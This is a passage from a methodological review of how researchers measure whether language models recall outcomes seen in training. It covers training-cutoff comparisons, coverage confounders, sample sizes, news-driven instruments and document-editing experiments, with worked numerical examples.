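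The researchers also asked the models for the title of a problem, given only its number. If GitHub mentions measure exposure, the models should recall the titles of frequently mentioned problems more often, but they did not, either before or after the cutoff. GPT-4's performance on topic labels was also unrelated to the number of mentions, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on frequently mentioned problems. The models may have memorized solutions that people copied to GitHub without the titles or labels, but this explanation is less convincing because the researchers counted mentions partly by searching for titles.

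GPT-4 had probably memorized some of the older problems, given the size of the fall in its pass rate and the flatter slope. The study provides weaker evidence that memorization rose steadily with the number of mentions.

### Results for newer models

Studies of models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured the effect of coverage on only one side of the cutoff. *KoAGE* (2026) measures it before the cutoff, using recently coined Korean words. Across five models, after adjusting for the age of the word, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each log unit of mentions in a collection of text, counting only mentions up to the year of each model's cutoff. Each extra year of age added 3.5 points. Part of the rise with mentions could come from common words being easier to work out from their parts, but *KoAGE* has no matching slope for words from after the cutoff to check this.

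Other studies compare accuracy before and after the cutoff without measuring coverage. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models that forecast events were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs. Removing the questions that models might have seen also changed which models looked best. Rankings on the 94 questions that remained had a correlation of only 0.53 with rankings on all 208. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, averaged about one point lower on questions about software projects asked after their cutoffs than on earlier ones.

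*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on bugs that crash the Linux kernel. It measured how often the model resolved the crash and, more informatively, how often it wrote nearly the same fix as the developers. For bugs that developers had fixed before the cutoff, the first rate was 6.85% higher than for later bugs, and the second was 22.73% higher. Many different fixes can stop a crash, so matching the developers' fix is better evidence of recall.

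Some tests show no drop after the cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones, although GPT-5.4 had only three later items. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested how well models wrote classes, which are self-contained units of a program, and rated the differences negligible.

The wording of the questions explains some of this variation. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics papers. Three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower at filling in missing words from the abstracts when the papers came from after their cutoffs, and the drops were 3.5 to 5.3 points on another set of papers. But eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher after their cutoffs on multi-step problems that a language model wrote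 from theorems in the papers. Training on a paper may therefore not help a model answer a particular question about it.

Accuracy can also drop because the questions are harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on puzzles from an online forum. All nine did worse on puzzles from May and June 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Six of the models had stated cutoffs before May 2026, and their accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points. The other three had stated cutoffs in June 2026, so they could have seen at least some of the new puzzles, yet their accuracy fell by an average of about 15 points. These averages are imprecise because there were so few new puzzles. Still, the pattern suggests that the new puzzles were harder, or that very recent text had little effect on what the models learned.

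### Using other models as a comparison

Comparing models with different cutoffs can help separate recall from changes in the questions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares how seven models rate companies' calls with investors during 2024. Only DeepSeek and Qwen had cutoffs within that year, so any change in the other five models' ratings must have a cause other than the cutoff, such as a change in the calls themselves. The researchers subtract that change from the change in DeepSeek's and Qwen's ratings. The same approach would work for salience slopes. If the slope flattens at one model's cutoff but not for other models on the same questions, the flattening is probably not due to harder questions.

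Comparing whole models is riskier, because those with later cutoffs are usually more capable. Li and Shi tested whether models recognized the researchers named on the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, which appeared in December 2024. Models with earlier cutoffs recognized them 1% of the time, and models with later cutoffs 12%. But recognition of established researchers, whose work had been online for years, rose by 35 points between the same groups. Subtracting this from the 11-point rise for the report's authors gives −24 points, and Li and Shi conclude that the report's presence in the training text gave no extra boost. This assumes that recognition of little-known authors would otherwise rise by as many points as recognition of established researchers. The odds of recognizing the report's authors rose more than thirteenfold, so the conclusion is less certain than the subtraction suggests.

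Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, faced a similar problem when they grouped models by whether they could have seen a test. In a set of 12 models and 11 tests, nine of the tests had no model old enough to serve as an unexposed comparison. A larger set included a few such models, but they were old and weak. For one maths test, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged the questions. They got a stable, positive estimate only from a test released midway through the range of training cutoffs, so the exposed and unexposed models had similar ability.

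### Cutoffs that are not sharp

The regression treats the cutoff as a single date, but models are often trained on some later text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. GPT-4's developers acknowledged that its training included a small amount of later data. Models are also trained in several stages, and the later stages can use newer text. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

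A model's knowledge can also fade well before its stated cutoff, because people write about an event for years and the training text contains only the early coverage of recent events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated events. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reliable knowledge ended around September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021, so asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff.

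*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can tell real scholarly references from invented ones, also suggests that the cutoff is a gradual boundary. GPT-5.4's cutoff is about 11 months later than GPT-5.1's. On 2025 references published after both cutoffs, GPT-5.4's rate of rejecting real ones was 42 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1's. These references were closer to GPT-5.4's cutoff, so its training data may have covered their subjects better, but GPT-5.4 is also a newer model and may be better at the task.

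A blurred cutoff usually makes recall look smaller. Suppose that 20% of the elections labeled as after the cutoff were in fact in the training text, in both groups, and that the model did as well on them as on the older ones. In the earlier example, its accuracy after the cutoff would be:

- heavy coverage: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 80 = 57.6%
- light coverage: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51%

The gap after the cutoff would be 6.6 points instead of 2, and the estimated change in slope would fall from 23 points to 18.4. In general, the estimate shrinks by the share of later elections that the model had seen. It would shrink more if late training text were mainly about the most famous elections, because accuracy would rise only on heavily covered ones.

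The safest remedy is to leave out events near the boundary. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using the model's release date as a strict upper limit on its knowledge, as long as the developer does not later add information to the system prompt. Researchers can also leave out events from the last several months before the stated cutoff, because the training text may contain little about them. If the slope flattens gradually over those months, the model's knowledge probably fades the same way.

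### How many questions a study needs

Leaving out events near the cutoff leaves fewer questions, and the change in slope already needs a lot of them because it combines four accuracies, each with its own chance error. If *p* is the accuracy in a group and *n* the number of questions in it, the standard error is:

- standard error = √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four groups)

The largest possible value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, when accuracy is 50%. With 500 questions in each group, the standard error is then √(4 × 0.25/500), or about 4.5 points. If the groups after the cutoff have only 50 questions each, the standard error rises to √(2 × 0.25/500 + 2 × 0.25/50), or about 10.5 points.

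Xiao and Cheng use the common rule that the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The smallest detectable change in slope is about 12.5 points with 500 questions in every group, and 29 points if each later group has only 50. With the smaller later groups, a study would detect the 23-point change in the election example only about 60% of the time. Reliably detecting a 5-point change would take more than 3,100 questions in each group, or about 12,500 in all.

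Adding older questions barely improves precision when recent ones are scarce. Even with an unlimited number of older questions, 50 recent ones in each group would leave a standard error of 10 points. Adding models helps less than it seems to, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the time on puzzles that GPT-6.1 had failed, compared with 28% across all puzzles.

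The puzzle study shows how small samples limit this comparison. It had 56 puzzles from May and June 2026 and 163 from 2020 or earlier. If the researchers had split each set in half by how much attention the puzzles received, the standard error for the change in slope would have been about 15 points, and the smallest detectable change about 43 points. Using the exact amount of attention instead of two halves would make the estimate somewhat more precise.

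A larger sample reduces chance error, but not bias from other differences between the periods being compared. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's success before and after its stated cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. This interval does not rule out a benefit from contamination of more than 8.5 points, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics. Harder topics before the cutoff could hide a larger benefit.

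For the newest models, the main constraint is how little time has passed since the cutoff. Some leading models have stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, so by December there had been at most six months of later events to ask about. Researchers can wait for more events or test an older model, but an older model may rely on recall to a different degree than the newest ones do.

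## What else differs between well-covered and obscure items

Comparing the salience slope before and after the training cutoff isolates recall only if nothing else changes the slope at the cutoff. Heavily covered items differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often they appear in the training text. Any of these differences that also affects accuracy is a confounder, which can be mistaken for recall or hide it.

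| How well-covered items may differ | Usual effect on the slope | A check | Does the before-and-after comparison remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are easier or more predictable | Too steep | Score a simple method that cannot recognize the subject | Yes, if the gap in difficulty stays the same |
| The model knows more about the subject | Usually too steep | Give the same background for every item | Only partly |
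| Their outcomes were surprising | Too flat | Record what people expected beforehand | Yes, if surprises stay equally common |
| Question writers chose them differently | Either way | Sample from a complete list of events | Only if the method of choosing stays the same |
| Their answers are famous names | Usually too steep | Score famous and obscure right answers separately | Only partly |

### Some subjects are easier

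If national polls are more reliable than local ones, presidential races are easier to predict than mayoral ones, and the slope of accuracy against coverage will be too steep to measure recall alone. Obscure items can also be easier, which makes the slope too shallow. The human readers in Kandpal and colleagues' study, for example, did best on questions about obscure facts.

In Li's test of factual knowledge, models were better at naming things than at giving the year of their founding, and the gap was wider for prominent entities. Models also scored higher on entities founded between 1900 and 1950 (40% on average) than on those founded before 1800 (25%) or since 2000 (26%). Researchers should therefore compare famous and obscure items of the same type and period.

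Testing several models on the same items is another way to check whether well-covered items are simply easier. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three popularity groups by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about each. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 47% of the expected facts about the most popular group and 35% about the least popular, while Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% in every group. If popular entities were simply easier, both models should have done better on them, but Llama 4 Scout produced so few facts that a difference in difficulty might not have shown up.

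The most direct check is to test a simple method that uses the evidence but cannot recognize the subject. For elections, this could be a rule that always picks the poll leader. If the rule gets 75% of presidential races and 65% of mayoral races right, a model that relies only on polls should show the same 10-point gap, and only a larger gap would suggest recall.

### Knowing more about the subject

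Models know more about famous subjects, and this background knowledge produces a slope even though using it is legitimate reasoning.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They created two versions of more than 6,000 linked pages, identical except that one used real names and the other invented names, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. In one task, a model had to get from one page to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often with real names. Letting it read the pages narrowed the gap by only 9.3 points. Even then, in 35% of steps, its written reasoning mentioned something it had not read on any page. For instance, one model trying to reach a page about Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium.

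In a second task, the researchers gave models all the documents needed to answer a question. The models then did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Background knowledge therefore seems to help most when the prompt leaves something out, which supports putting the main facts in every question. However, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news made some forecasts better and others worse, partly because models relied too heavily on rumors.

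Background knowledge can also make a model's answers worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's stock, and simulated trading on its answers. They repeated the test with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". For headlines about large American companies from before the cutoff, the average daily return was 0.107% with the names and 0.138% without them. Recalling what the stocks did next should have raised the returns with the names, so some other effect of the names must have outweighed it.

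Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect. In one example, GPT-3.5 judged a headline about Facebook's privacy policy to be good news, but bad news once the name was removed. The stock fell 0.6% in the next trading period, although it rose 25% over the quarter. After the cutoff, returns for the large companies were still higher without the names (0.122% against 0.061%), but chance could explain the difference. In a second set of headlines, which included many smaller companies, removing the names no longer helped after the cutoff. If famous names distract a model more than obscure ones, the slope will be too flat and may hide recall.

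### Coverage that follows surprises

Journalists write more about unexpected outcomes. Mastrorocco, Ornaghi and colleagues found in *Man Bites Dog* that local US television stations gave more time to the weather the further temperatures were from normal. They found that an uncommon event could get up to 17% more coverage.

The stock market moves most likely to get news coverage were large ones on days when people had expected little to happen. Emir Kamenica, an economist who studied this coverage with Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, told Chicago Booth that they found no bias toward negative events. Their *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?* notes that many social scientists expect the news to have one.

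This bias makes recall harder to detect, because a model that reasons from the evidence will get surprising outcomes wrong. Suppose the leader in the final poll loses 45% of heavily covered elections and 15% of lightly covered ones. Suppose also that a model recalls 60% of the heavily covered results and 10% of the lightly covered ones, whether or not they were upsets, and predicts a win for the poll leader in the rest.

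| | Heavy coverage | Light coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from polls alone | 55% | 85% | −30 points |
| Accuracy with recall | 82% | 86.5% | −4.5 points |

A researcher who tested only elections before the cutoff would see almost no slope and might conclude that the model recalls very little. For elections after the cutoff, the gap would be −30 points, and the change of 25.5 points would reveal the recall.

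Looking only at upsets gives a more sensitive test. A model that otherwise follows the polls gets an upset right only if it recalls the result, so its accuracy equals the share of results it recalls, which is 60% with heavy coverage and 10% with light coverage. To identify upsets, the researcher needs a record of what people expected, such as polls or betting odds. Real models may also predict some upsets from other knowledge, so the researcher still needs upsets from after the cutoff for comparison.

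The researcher could instead count only articles from before the election. This excludes the extra coverage that an upset attracts, but also the articles that report the result. An unexpected event gets most of its attention after it happens, so a count that stops before then will often be a poor proxy for the model's exposure to the outcome.

### Questions taken from the news

Researchers who need many questions often have a language model write them from news articles. The method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, produces up to three questions from each article. But news articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to a yes-or-no question written from one is likely to be yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street,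 which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

The wording of a question can reveal its answer. A small language model from 2021, trained on such questions but given no news, correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based set, where guessing would give 50%. It scored only 55% and 59% on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The slope will be too steep if wording reveals more about the answers to questions on famous events than on obscure ones, and too flat if the reverse is true.

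The way items are selected can create a large accuracy gap between well-covered and obscure items, even when the wording of the questions doesn't hint at the answers. Suppose a test includes every presidential race but only those mayoral races that the national press reports. Suppose also that 30% of races of both kinds are upsets, and that the press reports 20% of mayoral upsets but only 2% of routine results. Upsets then make up 0.06/(0.06 + 0.014) = 81% of the mayoral races in the test. A model that always follows the polls will score 70% on presidential races and 19% on mayoral ones, a gap of 51 points without any recall.

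Forecasting sites have selection problems too, because their users ask about whatever interests them. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold has many about its users' own lives. Researchers often remove the personal questions by dropping all questions with few forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that this also removes many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly.

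The best remedy is to draw events at random from a complete list, such as an official record of every mayoral election in a year. If the questions must come from news articles, the researcher can train a small model on their wording alone and compare its accuracy on famous and obscure events. Some researchers also add altered copies of each question with the opposite answer, but the questions often remain too specific.

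### A preference for famous answers

A model may do well on famous items simply because it tends to give familiar answers, as the small models in Chan and colleagues' study did early in training.

A model's accuracy can depend more on how common the answer is than on how well known the subject is. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. Accuracy correlated at 0.45 with how common the answer was, but had little relation to how common the rarest clue was. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) studied which capital cities compressed or damaged models could still name. The country's popularity had no effect once the frequency of the capital's name was held constant.

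Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested the preference directly on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 12,210 multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They wrote several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong ones. All three wrong answers were more popular than the right one in the "popular trap" version and less popular in the "reverse control".

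The researchers also checked whether page views reflect how familiar a name is to a model. They compared each name's page views with the probability each model assigned to the name when it appeared without a question. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 for the smallest model to 0.85 for the largest. This supports using page views as a proxy for familiarity, especially for larger models, but it does not measure how often the names appeared in the training text.

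Abdallah and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.88 between a correct answer and the popularity of the chosen option in the popular trap, where the right answer is always the least popular option. Much of this correlation comes from the test's design, since even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation. Models chose popular wrong answers 53.6% of the time on average. The paper also reports a figure of 66%, but that is for one model on one set of questions.

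Accuracy is a better guide to how much the preference matters, and it barely changed. The 22 models averaged 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong answers, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse control. The researchers point out that 29% of the errors in the popular trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse control. But because average accuracy was nearly the same, the models must have gotten about as many questions right in the popular trap and wrong in the reverse control. The comparison may understate the preference, because famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out. Some reverse-control questions also used random wrong answers because there were not enough unpopular ones.

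Stronger models did lose accuracy in the popular trap. On 874 questions that require several steps, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% in the popular trap and 67.3% in the reverse control, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%. If famous items usually have famous answers, a gap of about 9 points is large enough to be mistaken for a modest amount of recall. Researchers can check for this by scoring questions whose right answer is the most famous option separately from the rest. As coverage increases, recall should raise accuracy on both groups, whereas a preference for famous names raises it on the first group and lowers it on the second.

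Familiarity can also affect whether a model commits to an answer. In Glasserman and Lin's study, GPT-3.5 could answer "unknown". Even after the cutoff, the companies it recommended buying were worth $46 billion on average and those it recommended betting against $70 billion, compared with $32 billion for the rest. A test that counts "unknown" as wrong would therefore favor famous companies.

### Conflict forecasts in 22 countries

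The effect of answering habits is especially clear in a study of armed conflict, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), which compared media coverage with models' forecasts for 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. The study's attention ratio divides a country's average monthly count of articles in GDELT, a news database, by its average monthly count of conflict events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova called countries with a ratio of up to 2 under-covered and those above 10 over-covered.

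The task in each test case was to predict whether conflict deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o received only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova compared them with a rule that always predicts escalation and with a logistic regression (a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome). The regression used 11 measures of recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's identity. It was fitted to the earlier months, and the test used the last 30 months for each country, or 660 cases in all.

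The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and missed escalations.

| | Under-covered | Middle | Over-covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 210 | 330 | 120 |
| Cases with escalation | 53 | 74 | 5 |
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Country-blind regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |

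Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases, so it scored the same as the simple rule. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 over-covered cases, so it missed all five that occurred. The results for individual countries imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and that GPT-4o did so for 14. For Israel, the most heavily covered country, Llama always answered yes and GPT-4o always answered no.

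Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. The results fit this description and do not look like recall that improves smoothly with coverage. A model that recalled more outcomes in well-covered countries would change its answer more often there, as the violence rose and fell. But a model given only a country and a date could also reasonably give the same answer every month, so this pattern does not show that the models cannot forecast from evidence.

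These habits would look like strong recall to a researcher who measured only accuracy. Calculated from the published scores, GPT-4o's accuracy is about 36% in under-covered countries, 61% in the middle group and 96% in over-covered countries. The 60-point gap is largely because escalation was rare in the over-covered group, where always answering no would be right in 115 of 120 cases.

The country-blind regression is a useful check on difficulty because it cannot recall anything about a country, so any difference in its performance between the groups must come from the cases themselves. Its F1 score is almost the same in all three groups and, across countries, is essentially uncorrelated with the attention ratio (−0.02). Nemkova therefore argues that poor data on under-covered countries cannot explain the language models' results, since the regression used the same data.

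Similar F1 scores do not prove that the groups are equally hard, because F1 also depends on how common escalation is. The regression, which has no memory of any country, is about 51% accurate in under-covered countries and 86% accurate in over-covered ones, a gap more than half as large as GPT-4o's 60 points. The safest comparison is between the model and the regression within each group, using the same measure.

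The regression is less useful for judging the models' forecasting ability, because its inputs included recent deaths and theirs did not. In a second condition, Nemkova gave the models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. Llama's overall F1 score fell from 0.374 to 0.252, and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. Scores improved only in the over-covered group, where GPT-4o now correctly predicted three of the five escalations. Nemkova concludes that the problem is how the models interpret the evidence rather than a lack of data.

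This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The models received counts of events, not deaths, and the counts ended before the 30 days of data that the regression used. Nemkova acknowledges that other kinds of evidence might have worked better. A model's F1 score can also fall while its accuracy improves, as Llama's did in under-covered countries. Llama no longer predicted escalation in every case, and its accuracy rose from 25% to about 61%.

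The over-covered group has only five escalations, so its scores are very imprecise. A model that missed all five might still catch up to about half of escalations in the long run, and the regression, which caught all five, might have a true rate of about half. GPT-4o's 120 identical answers are stronger evidence that it answers by habit than its five misses are that it forecasts poorly.

The groups also measure exposure poorly. A country can have a high attention ratio because it has little conflict. Poland and Belarus are examples, and neither had any escalations in the test. Ukraine is in the middle group despite having the most articles (1.1 million), because it also had the most conflict events. The counted articles are mostly in English, so the counts miss much of what a model might have learned about Mali from French newspapers or about Yemen from Arabic ones.

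Finally, the study does not separate cases before the models' cutoffs from cases after them. The test months run from about September 2023 to February 2026, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives GPT-4o's stated cutoff as October 2023. GPT-4o could have learned very few of the outcomes, so its scores are weak evidence about recall. Nemkova also ran both models on the earlier months, so the existing answers should be enough to compare results across the cutoff.

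### Differences that change at the cutoff

Let *R* be the part of the slope that comes from recall, and *C* the part that comes from everything else. The slope is *R* + *C*₁ before the cutoff and *C*₂ after it, so the change is:

- change in slope = *R* + (*C*₁ − *C*₂)

If the other differences have the same effect in both periods, *C*₁ equals *C*₂ and the two terms cancel out. Even a strong tendency of journalists to cover upsets doesn't distort the comparison if it is equally strong in both periods.

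An unusual run of results can disturb this balance. In the earlier example, upsets made up 45% of heavily covered elections and the slope changed by 25.5 points. If upsets made up only 25% of those elections after the cutoff, the model's accuracy on them would be 75% instead of 55%. The gap after the cutoff would be −10 points, and the estimated change would fall to 5.5 points, even though the model recalled just as much as in the earlier example.

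A change in how researchers choose questions has a similar effect. A study might take questions about older events from a forecasting site's archive and write questions about recent ones from news articles. The two sets could then differ in how strongly the wording hints at the answer and in which obscure events they include. Researchers need to use the same source and selection rules for both periods.

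Comparing results from before and after the cutoff is least effective at ruling out background knowledge and a preference for famous names, because both depend on what the model learned before its cutoff. Suppose a little-known candidate becomes famous a month after the cutoff. Page views will place her among the heavily covered candidates, but the model's training data won't include that coverage. If familiarity adds 10 points to accuracy on famous candidates, and half of the famous candidates after the cutoff are newcomers like her, the slope will fall from 10 points to 5. This drop would look like evidence of recall even if the model had never recalled a result.

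Counting articles about the candidates separately from reports of the result also helps here. For elections after the cutoff, the candidate count has to stop at the cutoff instead of at the vote. Adding such measures to the regression controls only for differences that researchers have thought of and can measure, but coverage that varies by accident can also balance the ones they have missed.

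## Coverage that varies by accident and text planted on purpose

Coverage varies by accident when something unrelated to an event determines how much journalists report on it. Researchers can also create differences in exposure by choosing what goes into the training text.

### Disasters that compete with other news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. American television networks were busy covering a school shooting near Atlanta that day and did not report the storm. They had covered an Indian storm of similar size about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The US government gave relief to victims of the earlier storm but not the later one.

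Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) begin *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* with these two storms. They wanted to know whether news coverage makes the US government more likely to send relief. Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so comparing covered and uncovered disasters would exaggerate the effect. Eisensee and Strömberg instead looked at how much other news there was after each of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002.

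They measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games took place in the days after the disaster and, separately, by how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three segments, averaged over the following 40 days. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, for example, those segments took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour program. The regressions controlled for the country, type of disaster, month and year.

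| Competing news | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief | Change in relief divided by change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | Down 5 points | Down 6 points | 1.1 |
| 2.4 more minutes for the top three segments | Down 4 points | Down 3 points | 0.74 |

The ratios come from unrounded figures. A ratio of 0.74 means coverage raised the chance of relief by 74 percentage points. A ratio of 1.1 would mean 110 points, which is impossible, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 9% of the disasters happened close enough to an Olympic Games to be affected. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate an effect of 68 points (standard error 25) when they use both measures together and control for the number of people killed and affected.

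These large effects apply only to disasters whose coverage depended on how much other news there was. An enormous earthquake gets coverage and relief whatever else is going on, and a small landslide usually gets neither. Across all disasters, the researchers think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points.

### The same ratio for a language model

Economists call competing news an instrument, meaning something that changes coverage but has no other connection to the outcome. No study seems to have used competing news this way to test a language model, so the design below is a proposal.

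Suppose a researcher takes 2,000 mayoral elections from before a model's training cutoff. Half of the results came out on quiet news days and half on days when a distant disaster or a big sporting event filled the news. The researcher gives the model equally informative polls and asks who won. The invented results are:

| | Quiet days | Busy days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting the result (average log₁₀) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
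| Accuracy | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

A difference of 0.3 in the logarithm means that results on quiet days typically got twice as many articles. The effect of exposure is:

- (accuracy on quiet days − accuracy on busy days) / (exposure on quiet days − exposure on busy days) = 3 / 0.3 = 10

Each tenfold increase in articles therefore raises accuracy by 10 points. Better polling in famous races cannot produce this result if the mix of famous and obscure races is the same on both kinds of day.

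The ratio also avoids the shrinkage that noisy article counts cause in an ordinary regression, because random errors in the counts mostly cancel out in an average over a thousand elections. If a news database misses half of all articles in both groups, the difference in logarithms stays the same. But if competing news reduces the number of news articles and not other text about the result, such as Wikipedia pages, the model's exposure differs by less than the article counts do, and the ratio will be too low.

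### When the ratio would measure recall

Competing news has to change how much coverage the results receive. This is likely on television, where a program has a fixed length. A website can always publish another article, but it has a limited number of reporters, so a big story may still crowd out smaller ones. The researcher would have to check this in the article counts. Some news can instead increase coverage of similar events. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A researcher should therefore choose competing news unrelated to elections.

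The competing news must also affect accuracy only through exposure to the result. A national scandal would be a poor choice because it could turn voters against the governing party and cause upsets in town elections. If those upsets alone lowered accuracy by 1 point, recall would account for only 2 of the 3 points in the example, and the true effect would be 2 / 0.3 = 6.7 points, not the estimated 10. Dividing by a small difference in exposure magnifies even small errors. The Olympics are safer, but they fall at particular times of year, so the researcher would need to compare elections from the same months.

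Big news may also reduce coverage of the campaign, so some of the accuracy gap could come from missing background rather than missing results. Choosing news that broke on election night would help, since most campaign articles would already have appeared. The list of elections must be complete, because a list taken from news reports would leave out elections whose results the press missed on busy days.

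Elections held after the training cutoff provide a check, because the model's accuracy should be the same for those on quiet and busy news days. A gap in accuracy would mean that the two groups differ in some way other than coverage.

The main practical problem is sample size. With 1,000 elections in each group, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be about 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain it. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 4,000 elections in each group. Even then, the estimate would apply only to elections whose coverage depends on other news. We would learn little from it about presidential races, which always get heavy coverage.

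### The order of documents in training

Developers usually shuffle the training documents, so chance also determines how early each passage appears in training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this randomness in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict it. They studied eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the training order and saved copies of each model throughout training.

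A model gets better at predicting all text as it trains, including text it has never seen. The researchers therefore subtracted the improvement on passages held out of training:

- memorization = (change for trained passages) − (change for held-out passages)

They measured both changes in terms of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a passage. The measurements started just before the model trained on the passage. Suppose the average log-likelihood rises from −6,000 to −5,960 for trained passages and from −6,010 to −5,985 for held-out ones. Training on the passages then raised their average log-likelihood by 40 − 25 = 15. This is a difference-in-differences, like the comparison of salience slopes before and after the cutoff. The method assumes that both sets of passages would have improved equally without the training, which is plausible because of the shuffling.

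Lesci and colleagues applied this to about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorized more and forgot less, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. A passage's immediate effect was larger early in training, when each update changed the model more. But later updates overwrote much of what the models had learned, and by the end of the first pass through the data, they remembered the most recent passages best.

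A model may recall one event better than another, even if each had ten articles, because one event's articles happened to come late in training. An article count doesn't capture this timing. Since the training order is random, the timing adds noise to the link between coverage and recall.

Each exposure has a small effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents to OLMo 2's training once each and compared them with held-out partners. The model's predictions improved more for the added document in 85.4% of 4,832 pairs, but a single exposure raised the probability of each token by only about 2.2% on average. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) used random assignment to study a 7-billion-parameter model. Giving Wikipedia documents up to three times their usual weight in training had only a small effect on memorization compared with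 the natural variation across datasets.

All three studies measure how well a model predicts a passage, not whether it can answer questions about the passage. A passage can become slightly more probable long before the model can recall the facts in it.

### Editing documents and repeating part of training

Researchers can directly test how training text affects a model's answers by changing that text. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a whole model without some of its training documents. *Rewriting History* describes a method that needs less compute because it repeats only a short stretch of training.

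The researchers used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They found facts that a model had started to get right between two saved copies, and searched the text from that stretch of training for documents that mentioned them. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones, returned to the earlier copy and trained it on the edited text, keeping everything else the same. In other runs, they moved documents about facts that the model had learned later to an earlier point in training.

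One experiment used simple facts that link two names, such as a product and its manufacturer. Removing every document that contained both names lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Removing every document that contained either name stopped the models from learning the facts during that stretch of training. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

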